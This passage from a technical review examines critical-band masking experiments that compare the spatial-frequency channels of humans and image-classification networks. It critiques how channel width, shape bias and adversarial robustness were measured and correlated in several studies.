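| 7 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 28 | 2 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 3.4 |
| 56 | 2 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 3.4 |
| 112 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.4 |

A narrower curve would fit at least as well. With a height of 8 and *σ* = 0.30, the curve is 0.7 octaves wide, passes through both 2s and is even closer to zero elsewhere. No Gaussian fits these seven numbers best, because a taller, thinner one always fits slightly better. A fitting program stops when the improvement becomes too small to matter, and the published width of 1.00 octave is probably where it stopped.

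Rounding to zero also loses information, because level 0 covers every threshold above 0.16, whether it is 0.17 or 10. Each doubling of the threshold lowers the level by one on the paper's scale, so a threshold of 0.17 would be level 0.9 without rounding. In the extreme case where people's thresholds were that low at 14 and 112 cycles per image, the channel would be about 2.7 octaves wide, but the rounded data would be the same. Yancy and colleagues later obtained their 1.5 octaves by fitting the accuracies without first rounding the thresholds.

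In the supplement, Subramanian and colleagues also fitted a curve to each volunteer separately and averaged the results. This gave a bandwidth of 1.43 ± 0.54 octaves, compared with 1.00 from the fit to the averaged data. The centre was nearly the same, at 39.1 ± 3.0 cycles per image. They called the two sets of values similar and used the fit to the averaged data throughout the main paper.

The gap probably comes from the order of averaging and rounding. If the strongest noise at 14 cycles per image pushes a few volunteers' accuracy below 50 per cent, they get level 1 in that band and a wider curve. The group's average can still stay above 50 per cent, which gives the group level 0. The individual fits seem better for comparison with networks, because each network was also fitted individually. Measured against 1.43 octaves, ResNet-50's channel is 2.8 times as wide as a person's, not four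 times.

The centre frequency is more certain than the width. In both human estimates, it lies midway between the two bands where noise impaired recognition most, and no plausible change to the rounding would move it much.

The peak noise sensitivity, by contrast, misleadingly suggests that noise disturbs people more easily than most networks. The published human value is 1.00, higher than that of 44 of the 74 networks, and ResNet-50's is only 0.71. But if the reconstruction is right, people tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 in their two most sensitive bands, whereas ResNet-50's curve implies a threshold of about 0.03 there. The high human value comes from an untested frequency between those two bands, where the narrow human curve rises steeply.

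### When a sensitive observer looks like a broad one

Even with finer thresholds, the width would depend on the observer's overall sensitivity to noise. The width is taken at half the curve's height, measured from a zero that Subramanian and colleagues set by choosing the strongest noise. Raising the whole curve therefore changes the frequencies at which it reaches half height.

Two hypothetical observers whose filters have the same shape can have different measured channel widths if they differ only in overall sensitivity. Suppose the first has thresholds of 0.08 at 28 and 56 cycles per image and 0.32 at 14 and 112. The second tolerates a quarter as much noise in every band, so its thresholds are 0.02 and 0.08 at the same frequencies. At lower frequencies, neither observer reaches a threshold within the range of the experiment. The first observer gets levels of 2 and 2, with zeros elsewhere,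 and a channel about an octave wide. This is the human pattern. The second gets levels of 2, 4, 4 and 2, and a channel about 2.7 octaves wide.

Lowering ResNet-50's fitted curve by 1.4 levels roughly corrects for the network's greater sensitivity to noise of any kind. The curve then matches people at 28 and 56 cycles per image, has a level of about 1 at 14 and 112, and registers nothing in the lower bands. Its width drops from 4.0 to about 2.7 octaves, which is still wider than the human estimates of 1.0 to 1.5 octaves. About a third of the published width therefore seems to come from the network's general sensitivity to noise.

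The fixed criterion of 50 per cent could add to this effect. A network that gets 60 per cent of the clean pictures right has to lose only 10 points to reach the threshold, while one that gets 95 per cent right has to lose 45. The supplement describes an alternative criterion, set at half of each network's accuracy on clean pictures. Subramanian and colleagues tried it on some of their networks and found very similar channels, so the fixed criterion is probably not a large source of error.

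### Identical curves and a range that does not match

Because so few thresholds are possible, different networks often get the same results. The 74 networks in the supplement have only 34 different fitted curves, and 56 of the networks share a curve with at least one other. ResNet-50 has the same height, centre, spread and standard errors as five other networks, including the much deeper ResNet-101 and a ResNet-50 trained partly on pictures with altered textures, which were meant to make it rely more on shape. These networks may well use spatial frequencies differently, but this method could not detect the difference.

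It can also show differences where little should exist. The supplement includes a second ResNet-50, the baseline for a series of adversarially trained networks. It has the same architecture as the first and was also trained in the ordinary way, but its measured channel is 4.5 octaves wide instead of 4.0. Chance could easily produce such a gap. Each noisy condition had about 30 pictures, so a network's accuracy in one condition has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A network whose true accuracy is 59 per cent would score below 50 per cent on about one in eight sets of 30 pictures, and its threshold could then jump by a whole level.

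The range of widths differs between the paper and its supplement:

| | Narrowest | Widest |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 2.30 octaves, a ViT-B transformer | 5.98 octaves, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (*ε* = 1) |
| Supplement's fitted values | 2.28 octaves, the Noisy Student EfficientNet | 8.85 octaves, SqueezeNet 1.0 |

Here *ε* is the limit on the perturbations used in training. In the supplement, the ViT-B transformer has a width of 3.5 octaves, so the main text may give the EfficientNet's value for the wrong network. The widest network in the main text is missing from the fitted values. The supplement lists it among 12 networks that Subramanian and colleagues left out because they scored below 50 per cent on clean low-contrast pictures. SqueezeNet 1.0 and two other networks on that list nonetheless have fitted curves. Without those three, the widest channel is 6.4 octaves. The table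 of fitted values has 75 rows instead of 76, and one network appears twice.

These slips don't change the conclusion that the networks' channels were wider than the human one, but they do affect the summary figure of two to four times. By the supplement's values, the median network's channel is 4.2 octaves wide, and 44 of the 74 networks have channels wider than four octaves. The median is 2.9 times the 1.43 octaves of the individual human fits, which happens to fall in the middle of the published range.

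*Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports narrower network channels than the 2023 experiment, averaging about two octaves across 18 networks that sorted noisy pictures into all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The two experiments used different networks and tasks, so the absolute width of a network's channel evidently depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

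### Newer networks

Not all networks have a wide channel, although Subramanian and colleagues reported one in all 76 of their networks, a set they described as representative of popular designs. In *VFA*, Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to more than 1,200 models. Larger networks tended to have narrower channels, as did those trained on ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories.

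The detailed results come from vision transformers. The transformers include CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and its open counterpart OpenCLIP. BEiT learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, and BEiT-V2 did the same with guidance from CLIP.

| Network | Further training on labelled pictures | Channel width (octaves) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | none | 2.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | none | 2.9 |
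| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 1,000 categories | 3.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 12,000 categories, then 1,000 | 2.5 |
| BEiT ViT-L/16 | 22,000 and 1,000 categories | 2.6 |
| BEiT-V2 ViT-L/16 | 1,000 categories | 2.1 |
| BEiT-V2 ViT-L/16 | 22,000 and 1,000 categories | 0.8 |

The last network has a narrower channel than the 1.0 octave that Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues use for people. Training affects channel width, since the final stage alone widened OpenCLIP's channel from 2.9 to 3.8 octaves. Size matters less than they predicted. They extrapolated from their trend line that a network would need about 31 billion parameters, its adjustable numbers, to reach the human width, but one ViT-L transformer has already reached it with about 300 million.

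The networks' narrow channels need the same caution as the human one. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues found a version of BEiT-V2 that matched the human curve perfectly, but if thresholds are measured in steps as coarse as those of 2023, a perfect match requires only the same few whole numbers. A network that tolerates strong noise in most bands will also look narrow, for the same reason that a network sensitive to noise looks broad. Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) reported in *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma* that a considerable number of newer networks outperform people on pictures with noise in one frequency band. Part of the apparent convergence on the human channel may therefore be greater tolerance of noise at all frequencies.

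Researchers have measured related abilities in large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, but not the width of the recognition channel. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed eight such models patches of faint noise, each limited to one frequency band, and asked whether the picture contained a pattern. The contrast at which a model answered "yes" half the time gave its sensitivity at that frequency. None matched the human sensitivity curve in both shape and scale. Their correlations with it ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and some models' answers changed considerably when the question used a synonym for "pattern" or "visible".

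Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested object recognition, which is a different task from detecting a pattern, using a method close to critical-band masking. They added noise to photographs from ten easy ImageNet categories, one frequency band at a time and at equal strength in each, and measured how accurately two models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, classified them. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies where the model had been best at detecting patterns, which suggests that both models have a preferred band for recognition. The researchers did not search for the noise strength at which accuracy reaches a fixed criterion, so their results give no width in octaves to compare with the human one. They call the noise "adversarial", but it was random and not computed to fool the models.

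Other work on recent models is less directly relevant. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics ...*, tested how well the internal responses of general-purpose vision networks register faint patterns, alone or covered by gratings or noise. According to Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' summary, none of the networks had human-like contrast sensitivity, and many were far less sensitive than people at low frequencies. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested newer vision-language models, among them Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. It prompts a model to name either the object in a picture's coarse structure or the one in its fine detail. This tests whether a model can attend to a band on request, not which band it relies on without such an instruction.

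## What the 76 networks showed about shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether a network's channel bandwidth, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity predict its shape bias on cue-conflict images and its accuracy under a white-box attack. They fitted a straight line to each of these two behaviours against each of the three channel properties, separately for all the networks, the adversarially trained ones and the rest, which made 18 fits. At the 5 per cent level, about one of the 18 would look significant by chance, so they accepted only fits with a probability below 0.28 per cent (5 per cent divided by 18) of arising that way.

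### Narrower channels and shape answers

Most of the networks had a shape bias of only 0.1 to 0.2. Vision transformers scored higher, as did two kinds of enlarged convolutional network, the BiT networks and the Noisy Student EfficientNet. Across the whole set, networks with narrower channels were more shape-biased, and bandwidth alone explained 29 per cent of the variance in shape bias.

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If the networks' shape-bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, their variance would be 0.04. With no information about a particular network, the best guess would be the mean, which would typically be off by 0.20. Using the fitted line to predict the score from the network's bandwidth would reduce the average squared error to 0.0284, which is 71 per cent of 0.04. Bandwidth explains the other 29 per cent of the variance. The typical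 error would fall only to 0.17, the square root of 0.0284, so the improvement is smaller than "29 per cent" may suggest. "Explains" here means only "predicts", since the calculation would give the same result if shape bias determined bandwidth or if something else determined both.

The line's slope was −0.22 ± 0.04. Subramanian and colleagues present the human result as support for the trend, since people have both the narrowest channel and the strongest shape bias. But they give the slope without a unit, and their plot has a logarithmic bandwidth axis. If the slope is per octave, shape bias should rise by 0.22 for each octave the channel narrows. Going from the median network's 4.2 octaves to the human 1.0 would then add 0.70 and take a shape bias of 0.2 to 0.9, close to the 0.99 they use for people. If the slope is per doubling of bandwidth, the same change would add only 0.46, and the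 predicted shape bias would be well below the human value.

Including all three channel properties in the model raised the variance explained to 51 per cent, which would bring the typical miss in the example down to 0.14. Subramanian and colleagues found this surprising because researchers often think of shape as a complex feature. The five BiT networks show what the other two properties add. By the fitted values in the supplement, their channels are 3.9 to 4.6 octaves wide, close to the median, but their centre frequencies are low, at 24 to 29 cycles per image against a median of 33, and they tolerate more noise than most networks at the peak.

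Shape bias can also change a lot while the channel hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 only on stylised pictures, which keep the shapes of objects but replace their natural textures with artistic ones. According to Subramanian and colleagues, its channel is 3.7 octaves wide, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50. At a slope of −0.22 per octave, this difference should raise shape bias by 0.06. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured a shape bias of 0.81 for the network trained on stylised pictures and 0.21 for an ordinary one, a gain of 0.60, or ten times the predicted gain.

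The score also does not account for accuracy. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, point out that a network can score high if it classifies a few images correctly by shape and gives nonsense answers for the rest. Two networks with the same shape bias may therefore differ greatly in how well they recognise shapes.

### A strong attack and two groups of networks

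To measure robustness, Subramanian and colleagues attacked each network with projected gradient descent on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. The attack took up to 32 steps and had an L-infinity limit of 0.1. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, it could change each pixel by up to about 25 of the 255 grey levels.

This is a large perturbation for research on adversarial attacks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, describe perturbations with a limit of 3/255 as virtually imperceptible, and include an exaggerated limit of 30/255 only so that readers can see the noise. The 2023 attack is much closer to 30/255, so its results give little direct evidence about the invisible changes that adversarial attacks are best known for.

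Across all the networks, peak noise sensitivity weakly predicted white-box accuracy, but bandwidth and centre frequency did not. The adversarially trained networks lay clearly apart from the others in the plots, so Subramanian and colleagues fitted the two groups separately. Their main shape-bias result used all the networks without this split.

The adversarially trained group consisted of ResNet-50s that differed only in *ε*, the limit on the L2 size of the perturbations used in training. *ε* took ten values from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. In this group, the three channel properties together explained 66 per cent of the variance in white-box accuracy, and the more robust networks had wider channels and higher peak noise sensitivity. Among the remaining networks, those with narrower channels were more robust.

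Subramanian and colleagues suggest why there might be two groups. Accuracy under attack stays near its minimum until a network has some underlying resistance, then climbs steeply. Most ordinary networks would be on the flat part of that curve and the strongly trained ones on the steep part, so the two fitted lines might be approximating a single curve.

That can explain why one line is steeper than the other, but not why they slope in opposite directions. If resistance always fell as the channel widened, both lines would slope downwards. The line for the adversarially trained group slopes upwards, so either the groups differ in something other than width, or the relation between width and resistance changes direction.

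The figure of 66 per cent also comes from very few networks. A model with three predictors explains some variance even if none of them is related to the outcome, on average a share equal to three divided by one less than the number of networks. For 76 networks that share is 4 per cent, so the 51 per cent for shape bias is far above chance. For the ten networks of the adversarially trained series it is 33 per cent, and for six it is 60 per cent. The supplement lists fitted curves for only six of the ten, and it lists the three with the largest *ε* as having done too badly on clean low-contrast pictures to be tested. If only six networks entered the model, 66 per cent is about what three unrelated predictors would explain by chance.

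The single-property fits have the same problem. In a group of ten networks, one property must explain about 69 per cent of the variance to pass the 0.28 per cent significance test. The highest value on Subramanian and colleagues' plots is 48 per cent, and with ten networks, a fit that good would arise by chance about 2.6 per cent of the time. So the lines for the adversarially trained group can't have met the test as the paper describes it.

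### Stronger adversarial training, wider channels

The networks in the adversarially trained series have the same architecture and differ only in the strength of their adversarial training, *ε*, so any consistent change in the channel should be an effect of that training. Subramanian and colleagues report that as *ε* grows, white-box accuracy rises steadily, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs gradually falls, and the channel widens, moving further from the human width.

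The table gives the channel widths, nearly all calculated from the supplement's fitted curves. It also gives accuracies from Gavrikov and Keuper, who tested the same series on unaltered photographs and under an L-infinity attack limited to 0.5/255, much weaker than the attack in the 2023 experiment.

| Training limit *ε* | Channel width (octaves) | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under the weak attack (%) |
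|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 76 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 76 | 31 |
| 0.03 | 3.9 | 76 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 76 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 75 | 54 |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 74 | 61 |
| 0.5 | not given | 73 | 64 |
| 1 | 6.0 (main text only) | 70 | 64 |
| 3 | not given | 63 | 59 |
| 5 | not given | 56 | 54 |

As *ε* increases, the channel first narrows slightly, from 4.5 to 3.9 octaves, while accuracy under the weak attack more than doubles. The channel is not clearly wider than at the start until *ε* = 0.25, where the fitting error is about 1.5 octaves. Among the first five networks, the correlation between channel width and accuracy under the weak attack is almost exactly zero. A ResNet-50 trained on labels from CLIP, with no adversarial training, has the same fitted curve as the network at *ε* = 0.25, so a channel 6.4 octaves wide is not unique to adversarial training.

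The fitted curves at *ε* = 0 and *ε* = 0.25 differ mainly at low frequencies. The lower edge of the channel falls from about 7 to about 3 cycles per image. In each of the three coarsest noise bands, the curve rises by roughly one level, so about half as much noise reduces accuracy to 50 per cent. The upper edge was already beyond the finest detail the pictures can contain, so the widening at that end appears only in the fitted curve.

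Peak noise sensitivity falls from 1.30 at *ε* = 0 to 1.01 at *ε* = 0.25, the opposite of the reported trend. The networks with the largest *ε* must therefore account for the higher sensitivity reported for more robust networks. These networks' results are the least trustworthy in the series, because they misclassify so many low-contrast pictures without noise that a little noise in any band can push their accuracy below 50 per cent.

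Subramanian and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training makes networks less tolerant of noise in frequency bands that don't affect people. They describe this as vulnerability to a different kind of adversarial attack, but the noise in their experiment was random rather than computed to fool a particular network. The reduced tolerance still matters because a network may resist a deliberate attack and yet fail on a picture with coarse random blotches.

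*An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, 2023) reports that adversarial training reduces texture bias and increases shape bias. But adversarial training also widens the channel by about 2 octaves from *ε* = 0 to *ε* = 0.25, so a slope of −0.22 per octave would predict that shape bias falls by 0.43. The trend across all 76 networks therefore does not predict what happens when training changes one network's channel.

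### What a weaker attack changed

A limit of 0.1 is unusual, so Subramanian and colleagues repeated the robustness test with the more common settings of a 4/255 limit and 20 steps. Among the ordinary networks, those with narrower channels were again more robust. Among the adversarially trained networks, the correlation between bandwidth and white-box accuracy was no longer significant.

Their explanation is that the new attack was much too weak to separate these networks. They suggest that even fairly weak adversarial training was enough to resist it, so networks with very different amounts of training had almost the same white-box accuracy. That would leave almost no differences in accuracy for bandwidth to predict.

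The weak-attack results in the table do not fit this explanation. Gavrikov and Keuper used a limit of 0.5/255, and the network at *ε* = 0.01 still got only 31 per cent of the pictures right. A perturbation that stays within 0.5/255 also stays within 4/255, so a fully effective attack with the larger limit should leave that network with 31 per cent at most. The sizes of the perturbations do not fit the explanation either. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 6.1, which is larger than the limit used to train even the strongest network in the series.

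If the networks did score about the same at 4/255, there are two possible explanations. They may all have scored low, in which case they must have scored at least as low at 0.1, and the 66 per cent would describe differences among networks that nearly always failed. Or the attacks may have found perturbations much less damaging than their limits allowed, in which case the white-box accuracies overstate the networks' robustness. The networks and code are public, so anyone could rerun both attacks with more steps to see whether accuracy falls.

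The strength of the attack also affects which network counts as the most robust. Under a strong attack, with a limit of 0.1, white-box accuracy kept rising up to *ε* = 5. Under a weak one, with a limit of 0.5/255, it peaked between *ε* = 0.5 and *ε* = 1 and then fell by about 10 percentage points. The network at *ε* = 5 lost only 2.5 points to the weak attack, but it started from 56 per cent, while the network at *ε* = 0.5 started from 73. Accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore decides much of the ranking under a weak attack, while the training limit decides more of it under a strong one. If channels do keep widening with *ε*, robustness can rise steadily with bandwidth under the strong attack but rise and then fall under the weak one.

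The trend among the ordinary networks survived the change of attack, but it also calls for caution. The standard ResNet-50 classified only 18 per cent of pictures correctly under attack at 0.5/255, and an effective attack at 4/255 or 0.1 should reduce that further. A correlation among such networks reflects differences in how badly they fail, and may not extend to networks robust enough to be useful.

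### The case for narrowing a network's channel

Subramanian and colleagues argue that narrowing a network's channel to match the human one "may make neural networks even more robust", and they advise people who want robust networks to look for ways to do this. They base their argument on the difference between people and networks and on trends among the networks. Networks with narrower channels tend to have more shape bias and, among those without adversarial training, to be more robust.

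The 2023 paper also cites a precedent for borrowing from biology. Joel Dapello and colleagues made a network more robust by giving it a first stage tuned like V1, the first cortical area to process images. The 2023 experiment included one such network, VOneResNet-50. Its channel is 4.2 octaves wide according to the supplement, slightly wider than the ordinary ResNet-50's 4.0. The precedent supports imitating the brain's early visual processing, but the gain in robustness did not come with a narrower recognition channel.

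People supply only one data point, and only in the comparison with shape bias. Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, because that would require the equivalent of a network's weights. People also differ from the networks in their eyes, brains and lifetime of visual experience, any of which might make them robust. Their narrow channel could result from those differences without contributing to their robustness.

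The trend among ordinary networks is based on fewer independent cases than there are networks. The set includes eight versions of the HRNet architecture and six of DPN, and many of the networks share a fitted curve. The error of ±0.04 on the shape-bias slope is calculated as if each network were independent evidence, but much of the contrast comes from a few families, such as the vision transformers, whose members resemble one another in several ways.

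Architecture, size and training data also vary together across the set. The Noisy Student EfficientNet, which has the narrowest channel, was trained on extra photographs. The large vision transformer, at 3.0 octaves, differs from a ResNet-50 in both size and design. If more training data both narrows the channel and strengthens shape bias, channel width and shape bias will correlate even if neither affects the other. In that case, narrowing the channel by some other means would not strengthen shape bias. The same could be true of robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that correlations in earlier studies of this kind may be effects of architecture alone.

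Adversarial training gives the clearest evidence against the idea that robustness requires a narrow channel, since it makes networks more robust without bringing them closer to the human width. This does not refute the proposal outright, because widening could be a harmful side effect of a method that works for other reasons. A network that combined adversarial training with a narrow channel might be more robust than a network with only one of them. The 2023 experiment could not test this because it measured trained networks without changing them. Subramanian and colleagues leave open whether the relationship between channel properties and robustness is causal and call for experiments with more varied training data.

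Later papers have sometimes oversimplified the finding. Wolff and colleagues say the proposal to narrow the channel is in line with their own results, but they measured how closely networks' answers match people's, not resistance to adversarial attacks. Shao and colleagues write that robustness correlates with how much a network concentrates its reliance on the human channel, but the 2023 fits did not measure that concentration. They related robustness to the channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity, and a channel can be narrow without lying where the human one does. When Shao and colleagues trained networks to rely more on the human band, the networks became less robust.

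## The same question asked of 48 networks with one architecture

The 76 networks differed in both architecture and training, so either could have produced the trends among them. Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 networks that all have the ResNet-50 architecture and differ only in training.

Mixing architectures can produce a misleading correlation. Suppose ten transformers have channels 3 octaves wide and classify 20 per cent of attacked pictures correctly, while ten convolutional networks have channels 4.5 octaves wide and classify 10 per cent correctly. Even if width makes no difference within either family, narrower channels will correlate with robustness across all 20 networks, because the families differ in both. Using a single architecture rules this out. Gavrikov and Keuper report that many correlations from earlier studies disappeared once they fixed the architecture. They also left out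 networks trained on pictures from outside ImageNet, because those pictures might have included some similar to the test pictures.

Restricting the comparison to one architecture leaves no network with a channel near the human width. The narrowest channel among the 48 is 3.7 octaves wide, so we can't tell from these networks how one with a near-human channel would behave.

### Training methods, benchmarks and ranks

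One of the 48 is the ordinary ResNet-50. Fifteen come from work on adversarial training. Ten of these are the same L2 networks as in the 2023 series, and the other five were trained with L-infinity limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Twelve networks were trained on altered copies of the training pictures, ten used newer training recipes, and six were trained on unlabelled pictures before any labels were introduced. Three were trained on stylised pictures, and one kept its random initial filters throughout training.

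Gavrikov and Keuper measured accuracy on four groups of benchmarks. The first contains ordinary photographs: ImageNet's test pictures, the same pictures with corrected labels, and a newer set collected in the same way. The second contains digitally corrupted pictures and natural photographs that are unusually hard for networks to classify. The third shows objects in other styles, as sketches, paintings, toys and stylised photographs. The last is their weak white-box attack, which limits perturbations to 0.5/255. Each step of this attack was 2/255, four times the limit, so the search mostly jumped between the most extreme perturbations allowed and may have missed more damaging ones in between.

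The researchers ranked the networks on each channel property and each benchmark, then correlated the ranks. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The relation need not be a straight line, but one that rises and then falls can give a correlation near zero. To test significance, they shuffled one of the lists many times and counted how often the shuffled ranks gave a correlation at least as strong as the real one. They treated a correlation as significant if this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of shuffles. They tested 72 correlations, so three or four would be expected to pass even if no property were related to any benchmark.

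### A masking test that allows for weak networks

Gavrikov and Keuper also changed the masking test. They showed each network all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in every noise condition, compared with about 30 in the test by Subramanian and colleagues. The larger sample cuts the standard error near 50 per cent accuracy from 9 percentage points to about 0.2. They scored answers against all 1,000 ImageNet categories. This avoids the averaging rule that favoured small categories in 2023, but it rules out a comparison with people.

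The most important change is normalisation. They divided each network's accuracy in noise by its accuracy on the same low-contrast pictures without noise, and looked for the noise that brought this ratio down to one half. To see why this matters, suppose one network gets 85 per cent of the noise-free pictures right and another gets 55 per cent, and that noise in a band neither relies on much makes both lose the same share of their correct answers.

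| Noise (standard deviation) | Correct answers kept | Stronger network (%) | Weaker network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 85 | 55 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 76.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.04 | 80% | 68 | 44 |
| 0.08 | 70% | 59.5 | 38.5 |
| 0.16 | 60% | 51 | 33 |

The stronger network never falls below a fixed threshold of 50 per cent, so it gets level 0 in this band. The weaker network falls below it in the faintest noise and gets level 4, the maximum. If the same happens in every other unimportant band, the weaker network's channel appears to span the whole test range. Normalising changes the threshold to 42.5 per cent for the stronger network and 27.5 per cent for the weaker one. Neither network then falls below its threshold, so both get level 0.

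When Gavrikov and Keuper scored 1,000 categories without normalising, 27 of the 48 networks, including the ordinary ResNet-50, had a measured channel width of 11,295 octaves. Naming one of 1,000 categories is harder than naming one of 16, so these networks presumably scored below 50 per cent in every band, even in the weakest noise. That would leave the program fitting a bell curve to a flat line.

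### Do low scores explain the wide channels?

The same effect could explain the widening that Subramanian and colleagues reported in adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training severely reduces accuracy on low-contrast pictures. Gavrikov tested public networks on 17 sets of altered pictures that people had also classified, to find out whether adversarial training makes networks behave more like people. On the set with altered contrast, the ordinary ResNet-50 got 84 per cent right and people got 66 per cent. The ResNet-50 trained with an L2 limit of 3 got 32 per cent, and the one trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 got 29 per cent.

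In other respects, adversarial training did bring ResNet-50 closer to people. Its share of shape answers on cue-conflict pictures rose from 17 per cent to about 44, compared with 78 for people, and it recognised silhouettes more often. But its accuracy on pictures with uniform noise fell from 38 per cent to 26. Gavrikov suggests that adversarial perturbations mostly alter middle and high frequencies, so a network trained to resist them shifts to lower ones, which carry overall shape. This fits the 2023 curves, which widened mainly at the low end, but it doesn't explain why the networks stayed sensitive to fine noise.

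Subramanian and colleagues tried normalised thresholds on some networks and found that the channels hardly changed, but they don't say which networks, so this partial check doesn't settle the matter. For a network that starts at 85 per cent accuracy, normalising lowers the threshold only from 50 to 42.5 per cent, so a check on mostly accurate networks would have found little change even if the channels of weak networks changed a lot. Subramanian and colleagues kept the fixed threshold because they think accuracies normalised separately can't be compared across networks.

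Gavrikov and Keuper's normalised test covers the whole adversarially trained series, including the networks that had scored too low for the 2023 test.

| Training | Networks | Channel width (octaves) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipes | 10 | 3.7–4.7 | 23–40 |
| Stylised pictures | 3 | 4.3–5.7 | 12–22 |
| Altered copies | 12 | 4.5–6.4 | 16–51 |
| Unlabelled pictures first | 6 | 4.7 | 13–28 |
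| Random filters | 1 | 4.7 | 16 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 5.7 | 18 |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 0 to 0.1 | 5 | 5.7–6.5 | 19–54 |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 0.25 to 5, or any L-infinity limit | 10 | 7.4–10.5 | 53–66 |

The channel still widens, from 5.7 octaves at *ε* = 0 to 7.9 octaves at *ε* = 0.25, about as much as in 2023. A low starting score may have exaggerated some of the earlier widths, but it can't fully explain the widening.

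Normalising may not remove the problem entirely, because dividing the scores doesn't make a faint picture clearer to the network. If a network can barely recognise images at 20 per cent contrast, less noise may be enough to halve its accuracy in every band, and that general sensitivity would still widen its measured channel. A better test would adjust the contrast for each network so that all of them have the same accuracy without noise. The largest widths are also partly guesswork, since the seven noise bands together span only seven octaves.

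### Wider channels go with resistance to attack

Gavrikov and Keuper describe the link between bandwidth and adversarial robustness in two incompatible ways. In their discussion of bandwidth, they call the correlation negative, which would mean that networks with narrower channels resist attacks better. At the end of the same section, they write that a lower bandwidth seems necessary for generalisation except for adversarial robustness, "where the opposite holds", which would mean that networks with wider channels resist attacks better.

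The coefficients show that the second statement is correct. Gavrikov and Keuper give a correlation of +0.49 across all 48 networks and +0.65 among the 15 adversarially trained ones, and recalculating the second figure from the published widths and accuracies also gives +0.65. All ten networks with channels wider than 7 octaves got more than 52 per cent right under attack, and only one of the other 38 did. The faulty passage also places the adversarially trained networks at the lowest bandwidths, but their measured bandwidths are the highest, so Gavrikov and Keuper probably had the scale backwards when they wrote it.

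Networks with narrower channels did better on the other benchmarks. The correlation between channel width and performance was −0.72 for ordinary photographs and −0.76 for corrupted or hard ones. Without the adversarially trained networks, the correlations were still −0.57 and −0.54. On this evidence, a narrow channel goes with good performance in general but not with resistance to attack. Part of the correlation for corrupted pictures may be circular, because some of the corruptions are random noise, and a network that tolerates noise will tend to have a narrow measured channel.

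The correlation of +0.49 comes mostly from the gap between the strongly adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among the ten widest networks, width and accuracy under attack are almost unrelated. Among the 33 networks from other kinds of training, Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation. The correlation calculated from the published values is about −0.30, in the same direction that Subramanian and colleagues had reported for ordinary networks, but with this many networks its magnitude would have to be roughly 0.34 to be significant.

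The 15 networks are also "extremely homogenous", according to Gavrikov and Keuper, because their training settings were identical apart from the attack. They are closer to 15 measurements of one method than to 15 independent cases, and the permutation test does not account for this. Gavrikov and Keuper say they can neither prove nor rule out a causal link with these networks.

The result also depends on the version of the test. Gavrikov and Keuper ran the original procedure, with 16 categories and about 30 pictures per condition, on the same 48 networks. They saw no reasonable correlation between any channel property and any benchmark, except among the adversarially trained networks alone. With normalisation added, the only correlations across all networks were between centre frequency and accuracy on ordinary and corrupted pictures, and these were mostly due to a few adversarially trained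 networks.

More worryingly, a network's channel in the 16-category test did not correlate with its channel in the 1,000-category test. Gavrikov and Keuper consider their own version the better measurement, and it is certainly less noisy because it uses many more pictures. But if channel width were a stable property of a network, both versions should rank the networks in roughly the same order. Either 30 pictures are too few to rank ResNet-50s, or the width depends heavily on the task.

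### Centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity

Gavrikov and Keuper found no correlation between centre frequency and any group of benchmarks, whether across all the networks, among the adversarially trained ones or among the rest. They present this as a contrast with the 2023 paper, but the two papers largely agree on adversarial robustness, since centre frequency alone did not predict white-box accuracy in the 2023 paper either.

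Peak noise sensitivity barely varied. Gavrikov and Keuper measured exactly 1.00 for 34 of the 48 networks, and they concede that the metric may not capture trends in a study like theirs. None of their values exceeds 1.00, although several of the 2023 fits did, so their fitting program probably capped the height of the curve. A cap would also affect the widths, because a curve that can't rise above the cap has to widen to fit several high thresholds in a row.

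The larger sample also did not make the measurement much finer, because the thresholds still fall on the same few noise strengths. The 48 networks have only 20 different fitted curves among them, and 13 networks have the same curve, which is 4.74 octaves wide.

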